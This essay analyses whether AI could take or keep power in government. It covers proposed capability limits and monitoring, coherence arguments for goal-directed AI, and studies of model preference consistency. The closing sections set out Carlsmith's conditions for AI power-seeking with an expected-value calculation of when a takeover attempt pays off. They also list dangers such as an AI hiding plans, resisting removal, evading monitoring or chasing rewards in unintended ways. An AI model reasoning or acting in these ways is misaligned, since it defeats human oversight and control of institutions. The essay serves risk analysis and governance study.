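Taking power without permission does not require superhuman ability. Human hackers robbed Binance, and an AI with their skills might do something similar. But stealing money did not give the thieves authority to govern, and nobody at Binance now treats their decisions as binding. A thief who wanted to rule would have to use the money to get people to obey, by paying them, threatening them or winning them over, and each of these gives somebody a chance to refuse or raise the alarm.

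The restrictions that work on human employees should work fairly well on AI of ordinary ability. A bank that requires two signatures for a large payment can apply the same rule to an AI. However, two copies of the same model are not as independent as two people, as Anthropic found when it gave its AI shopkeeper an AI manager.

A larger difficulty is that the people responsible for restricting an AI's power may hand power to it instead. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods are well suited to an organisation that wants to keep its AI under control. But they would not stop a president who wanted an automated army, and a company might gradually abandon them if its rivals saved money by doing without them.

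### What a limit on capability would miss

In late 2026, AI companies began to discuss limits on capability itself. On November 30, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

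OpenAI prefers to measure its models by perplexity, or how well a model predicts the next piece of text, though it also uses other evaluations. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published earlier that month by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's figures on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, and the third model as someone choosing among 2.1. The test text was OpenAI's own code, so the figures are very little direct evidence of skill at governing.

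Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. He also acknowledges that perplexity does not capture all progress. Models that reason step by step are much more capable, but the reasoning does not lower their perplexity.

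In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that the measure has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One of his main objections is that it covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and ignores the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家 gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. In it, "loss" is the logarithmic measure that Pachocki uses, and the capability score comes from an index based on tests of the finished model.

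| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, and that limiting only pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, independent auditors working inside the companies, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next one.

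Limits like these could do a lot to prevent Bostrom's scenario. Delaying the use of each model to build its successor would slow the feedback that lets one project pull far ahead. Better monitoring would also make it harder for AIs to conspire or hide a loyalty, as long as the plotters don't control the monitoring.

A limit on how far AI may exceed people still permits AI that equals them. A model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, is the same whether a company runs one copy or 300 million. A model loyal to one general may have the same perplexity as one loyal to the constitution. Ministries could hand over their work to systems well below any limit and find years later that they could no longer take it back.

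A worldwide limit could even help an AI institution that was already in power. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a human-level ruler faces a threat from anyone who builds something more capable, and a strictly enforced limit would remove that threat. Limits shouldn't be rejected for this reason, since without them Bostrom's route stays open, but it matters who enforces them and whether other people can check that the enforcers obey them too.

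OpenAI's leaders have recognised that capability is only part of the danger. In September, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Sam Altman named two outcomes to avoid: losing control of the future to AI, and letting one person or company use AI to impose their worldview on everyone else. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also reject a gradual handover of control. Altman said preventing one would mean dealing with competitive pressure and with accidental and deliberate transfers of control. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that rejecting a handover is enough, because very strong forces will push towards one. He is writing about superintelligence, but a company that replaces its managers with AI to keep up with a cheaper rival is under the same pressure, even if the AI is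 much less capable.

Limits on power would have to use different measures, such as how many copies of an AI one person commands, who can retrain them, and which jobs in the army and the courts people still hold. Governments could also test whether they can still remove a system. Once a year, a ministry could switch off its AI for a week and see whether its staff can still pay pensions. If they can't, even a system that predicts text badly has become very hard to remove.

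## Must a ruling AI be goal-directed?

A ministry can switch off its AI for a week only if the AI does not prevent it. Many writers on AI risk expect a capable system to try to stay on, because it cannot achieve anything while it is off. They assume the system is goal-directed, meaning that it chooses actions for their outcomes. According to a well-known argument, any sufficiently capable AI will become goal-directed, whatever its designers intended.

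### The money pump

The argument starts with a ruler who has circular preferences. The ruler prefers plan A for a new port to plan B, B to C, and C to A. Plan A is in force. A contractor offers to replace it with plan C for 1 million, and the ruler, who prefers C, pays. The contractor then offers B in place of C, and finally A in place of B, at the same price each time. The ruler is now back at plan A and 3 million poorer, and the contractor can repeat the offers.

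Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a dean who takes $60 from a new professor by leading them around a circle of three contracts. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses pizza toppings, and also cites the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time in taxis.

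A government can have circular preferences even if nobody in it does. In a cabinet of three, one minister ranks the plans A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so if the cabinet decides by majority vote, its preferences are circular.

Inconsistency can waste resources even when nobody exploits it. Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one person with money that could have saved 30. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he hates the idea.

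A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern connects consistency to maximising. It says that an agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of one scale of outcomes exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
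- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative is the same in both gambles.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble between them is worse.

If the agent values plan A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, it values an even chance of A or C at 5, so it chooses B over that gamble.

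The argument for goal-directed AI then has four steps:

1. Other people can lead an agent that breaks these conditions into a certain loss.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not stay open to certain losses.
3. It will therefore act as if it were maximising the expected value of one scale of outcomes.
4. An agent that does this is goal-directed, and power helps with almost any goal.

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency takes too much computing on complicated problems. But he thinks a very powerful AI might still look consistent to people, because any remaining inconsistencies could be too subtle for them to notice.

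### Consistent rulers believe lies too

Consistent preferences protect a ruler against money pumps but not against lies. The evidence that capable systems are easy to manipulate therefore doesn't refute the second step. It suggests that a ruler can be as able as any minister and just as easy to fool, but the resulting losses come from lies, not money pumps.

Suppose a ruler with perfectly consistent preferences must decide whether to repair a dam. The repair costs 10 million and removes the risk of a collapse, which would cost 500 million. Engineers put that risk at 10 percent, so leaving the dam alone has an expected cost of 50 million, and the ruler ought to repair it. But an official who wants the money for something else reports a risk of 1 percent. The expected cost now looks like 5 million, so the ruler, reasoning correctly from a false figure, leaves the dam alone. The ruler's consistency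 even helps the official, who can work out that reporting any risk below 2 percent will prevent the repair.

Most of the known cases of AI manipulation resemble the dam example. KataGo played to win throughout and lost because it misjudged the position. Anthropic's AI shopkeeper accepted one employee's account of how his colleagues had voted. The persuasion experiments are harder to classify, because GPT-4o mini gave different answers to the same request depending on whether the user claimed to feel like family. A manipulator might be able to turn that inconsistency into a money pump by changing the wording each time he wanted a different answer.

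So an AI's belief in lies is little evidence that it would keep circular preferences. It does show that capability doesn't automatically remove a harmful weakness, so the second step needs a specific reason to expect circular preferences to disappear. One fairly good reason is that a money pump shows up in the ruler's own accounts, as three payments and an unchanged plan, whereas a lie about a dam may leave no trace until the dam breaks. Developers would therefore probably find and remove circular preferences sooner than gullibility.

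### Is full consistency worth having?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that competition will push AI towards consistent preferences, mainly in situations where exploitation is likely, but won't make it perfectly consistent. A money pump works only if someone knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the things to be traded. Such a person can usually take advantage of the agent in other ways, by lying, making threats or exploiting better knowledge of the market. Company boards also survive fierce competition, even though majority voting can lead them to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. And consistency takes computing power and development work that could make the AI better at something else.

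This seems right about AI in general, but a governing AI would be at greater risk of exploitation than most, because it would control a lot of money and anyone with a copy of it could map its preferences in private. The hospital example also shows that inconsistency wastes money even when nobody exploits it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first step. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he reviews the theorems that writers on AI risk have cited and finds none showing that an agent must either maximise expected value or risk a sure loss. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about losses. Money-pump arguments are, but they need further assumptions about how the agent behaves.

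Thornley mainly challenges completeness, the assumption that an agent offered any two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Some people could not rank a Fabergé egg against their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose it. If the dollar makes no difference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Rulers could easily have such gaps, such as between building a hospital and preserving an ancient forest on the same site.

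A gap in a ruler's preferences can also lead to a loss. Suppose he gives up a hospital to keep a forest, then gives up the forest for the same hospital with ten fewer beds. Neither choice goes against his preferences, but he has lost ten beds for nothing. Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, the ruler would keep the forest, which he does not consider worse than the smaller hospital. He would avoid the loss without having to weigh forests against beds on a single scale.

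The policy requires the AI to remember its past choices. An AI that starts afresh with every case would not know that it had turned down the larger hospital, so someone would have to keep a record for it. Thornley's proof that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences also assumes that the agent knows in advance which choices it will face, and governments rarely know this. Still, a ruler can be capable and hard to exploit without maximising anything.

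Continuity causes a smaller problem for the first step. Bales notes that the best argument for continuity does not involve a certain loss, as a money pump does. It shows only that some agents who violate continuity would pay a fixed sum, say a penny, to avoid even the tiniest risk of a disaster, which may be unwise.

### Consistent about what?

Even an AI with perfectly consistent preferences might not be goal-directed. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues that a superintelligent agent could act without any goal in mind because someone programmed it that way. His argument relies on the fact that any behaviour maximises something. For example, an official who stamps forms in the order they arrive gets the highest possible score on a scale that gives 1 for stamping the next form and 0 for anything else. The official is perfectly consistent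 by this measure, even without trying to bring about any particular outcome.

For the same reason, an observer cannot identify a money pump just by watching. The EU's treaties require the European Parliament to hold sessions in Strasbourg, and France wants to keep them, so the Parliament repeatedly pays to move there from Brussels and back. Someone who saw only the moves could conclude that it has circular preferences.

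Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agrees that consistency does not rule out any behaviour, but thinks it can make some kinds more likely. Her argument depends on whether an agent's behaviour fits the preferences it actually has. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other is stuck disagreeing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to settle the conflict and will probably drive off. Similarly, an AI that noticed a conflict among its preferences and could change them would have a reason to do so. Grace guesses that such changes would tend to make it more goal-directed.

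Grace does not claim to know how strong this force is. It has not made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years. An agent's attempts to fix its own inconsistencies can also fail. In her later list of counterarguments for AI Impacts, Grace describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears. This leaves it as inconsistent as before, because it still prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, yet it values bananas the same as oranges and oranges the same as pears.

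The stronger reason to expect goal-directed AI is that companies train models to complete tasks by rewarding them for results, and a model that makes no progress earns little reward. Shah himself expects that superintelligent AI would probably be goal-directed by default, because such systems are economically efficient. The researcher Wei Dai replied that the alternatives might also come to approximate goal-directed agents under competitive pressure. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, and he hoped to convince developers of that. If Shah and Dai are right about the pressure, goal-directedness depends partly on what companies choose to reward, and a government buying an AI could ask for something else.

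### Do preferences become more consistent with capability?

Researchers have begun to test whether language models have consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred. The outcomes came from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 percent.

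Models can state a preference without having to act on it, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. Again, more capable models had fewer circular preferences. Position bias may explain part of this trend. Several models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the question, and a model that always picks the first option will make circular choices whatever it prefers.

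Other tests are harder to pass. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) used 100 ladders of graded options. One ladder ran from saving ten lives to saving a thousand. When each rung is compared with the same set of other outcomes, a consistent model should favour it more strongly than the rung below. The models often failed to do this, which casts doubt on whether the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found extend to new cases. There were also signs that smaller models might be more consistent than the large models used to train them, the reverse of the earlier trend.

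The inconsistencies do not look like random noise around a single ranking. If they were, a model that picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset tested. This is compatible with the low number of circles, because a model that picked A over C 60 percent of the time would break the rule without having circular preferences. As the title suggests, several rankings predict the models' choices better than one. Such a model resembles the cabinet with three ministers, and someone who learned which wording brings out which ranking could exploit it.

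A manipulator could also add options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices between investments almost never formed cycles, with transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1. But the models broke another condition, that adding a third option should not change the relative odds of choosing each of the first two. In a public tender, a bidder might submit a second, slightly worse offer to make the first look better. A simple money pump would therefore probably fail against a leading model, but a manipulator who controlled the wording or the shortlist would have a better chance.

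An AI can also have preferences without pursuing goals. The models that Wang, Lobanova and colleagues tested preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, and technical work to real estate. Such preferences are about what to do next and need not involve any plan for the world. The models also strongly avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. On the researchers' scale, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. A governing AI that could choose which problems to examine first might therefore leave the embarrassing ones until last, even if it had no further aim.

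### Erratic on hard tasks

A consistent ranking of options is of little use to an AI that cannot stick to it during a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing the wrong aim or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose two officials should each pay a claimant 100. One always pays 110, while the other pays 90 or 110 with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 100, but it is all bias for the first official and all variance for the second. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "incoherence", which is 0 for the first official and 1 for the second.

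Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors in the long attempts were much more incoherent, although accuracy was about the same.

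Larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their errors were more coherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally or less coherent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, their ability to identify the lowest point improved faster than their ability to move steadily towards it.

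Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a bad goal consistently. But the models they tested are more than a year old, and today's can work steadily for much longer. Every task also had a right answer that the training rewarded, and the researchers warn that bias could dominate if developers reward the wrong thing. A benefits office that rewarded its AI for closing cases quickly might get a system that consistently closed cases it should have kept open.

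A government could also make its AI more coherent without changing the model, by averaging the answers of many copies. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of copies, but bias did not change. If a model's error is 80 parts variance and 20 parts bias, averaging 32 copies cuts the variance to 2.5, so the total falls from 100 to 22.5, almost 90 percent of which is bias. The office's mistakes would be much smaller, but nearly all would push in the same direction. Averaging also works only for decisions that many copies can consider before anyone acts, because an action such as closing a border can't be repeated and averaged.

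### Governing by rules

Much of government consists of applying rules to individual cases without pursuing an outcome in each one. A licensing office checks that a driver is old enough, sees well enough and has passed the test, then issues a licence without considering whether that driver will make the roads safer. Courts, too, mostly ask what the law requires, and people would be alarmed by a judge who decided each case by its likely effect on the crime rate, even if crime fell.

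An AI could do such work without being goal-directed. Grace imagines a machine made of a huge number of "if X, then Y" rules, which could keep a house tidy without looking for new ways to make it tidier. She sees no pressure for it to become more consistent, unless some of the rules lead it to change itself. She observes that employers often prefer people who follow rules to those who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. Shah suggests a more flexible AI that carries out instructions while following human norms, including the norm that people may give it new instructions.

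However, rules don't cover every situation. If an epidemic closes the test centres, the licensing office stops issuing licences, while an official who cared about getting nurses to work would look for a substitute for the test. Someone also has to write the rules, which means choosing between outcomes such as safer roads and cheaper licences. A parliament can make those choices and leave the AI to apply them, much as German law allows full automation only where an office has no discretion. An AI that also wrote the rules would need some way to compare their effects, and would be much closer to having goals.

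A rule-following AI might also lead to a goal-directed one. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a forum post that its writer calls low-confidence speculation, argues that humans, other animals and trained AI models have values that depend on context and do not maximise anything fixed. A commenter replied that such agents could still build a system that maximises something fixed. A ministry's rule-following AI could introduce such a system through ordinary purchasing, if a rule required it to buy the software with the best results.

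### When would an AI seek power?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has listed what must be true for an AI to rationally try to take over the world, and most of the list also applies to smaller grabs for power. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them and carry them through, and it must consider plans that involve seizing power. It must care about outcomes over a period long enough to seize power and use it. Finally, it must judge the attempt better than its best peaceful alternative.

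The last condition matters most for an AI of ordinary ability. Suppose the AI values success at 100, failure at −100 and continuing to do its job at 50. With a chance of success p, an attempt is worth 100p − 100(1 − p), which exceeds 50 only if p is above 75 percent. If the AI valued failure at 0 instead, a chance above 50 percent would be enough. Carlsmith points out that classic arguments for AI risk tend to assume an AI that could take over very easily and in many different ways. In that case, p is close to 1 and even a slight preference for power makes an attempt worthwhile. A weaker AI's choice depends heavily on how much it dislikes failure, how content it is with its job and how reluctant it is to lie or hurt people. But an AI already in office has better odds than one outside, because keeping power is often easier than seizing it.

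Many of the dangers of AI rule do not require these conditions.

| Danger | Does the AI need goals? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It hides its plans or resists removal to protect them | Yes | It has to act now for the sake of a later outcome |
| It gathers money, copies or offices as a means to something else | Yes | There has to be something else that it wants |
| A president uses it to stay in office illegally | No | The president supplies the goal |
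| A ministry can no longer work without it | No | Staff lose their skills or their jobs |
| It applies an unlawful rule to everyone | No | Australia's Robodebt scheme did this with simple arithmetic |
| Someone feeds it false records | No | It only has to act on what it receives |

The first danger can arise even if the AI has no goals. An AI might follow a rule to reject any change to its instructions that lacks a valid digital signature. If the only official who could sign died without passing on the key, the AI would keep rejecting changes, and people would struggle to replace it even though it had no goal of staying in power.

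Carlsmith's condition about time suggests that limiting how far ahead an AI's goals extend could reduce the dangers that depend on its having goals. An AI that cares only about processing today's licence applications correctly has little use for power next year. The same limit would be awkward in a finance ministry, because someone has to care what happens to pensions in 40 years. A government could leave that concern to people and ask the AI only for forecasts, or it could give the AI the long-term goal and accept that it would have a reason to stay in office.
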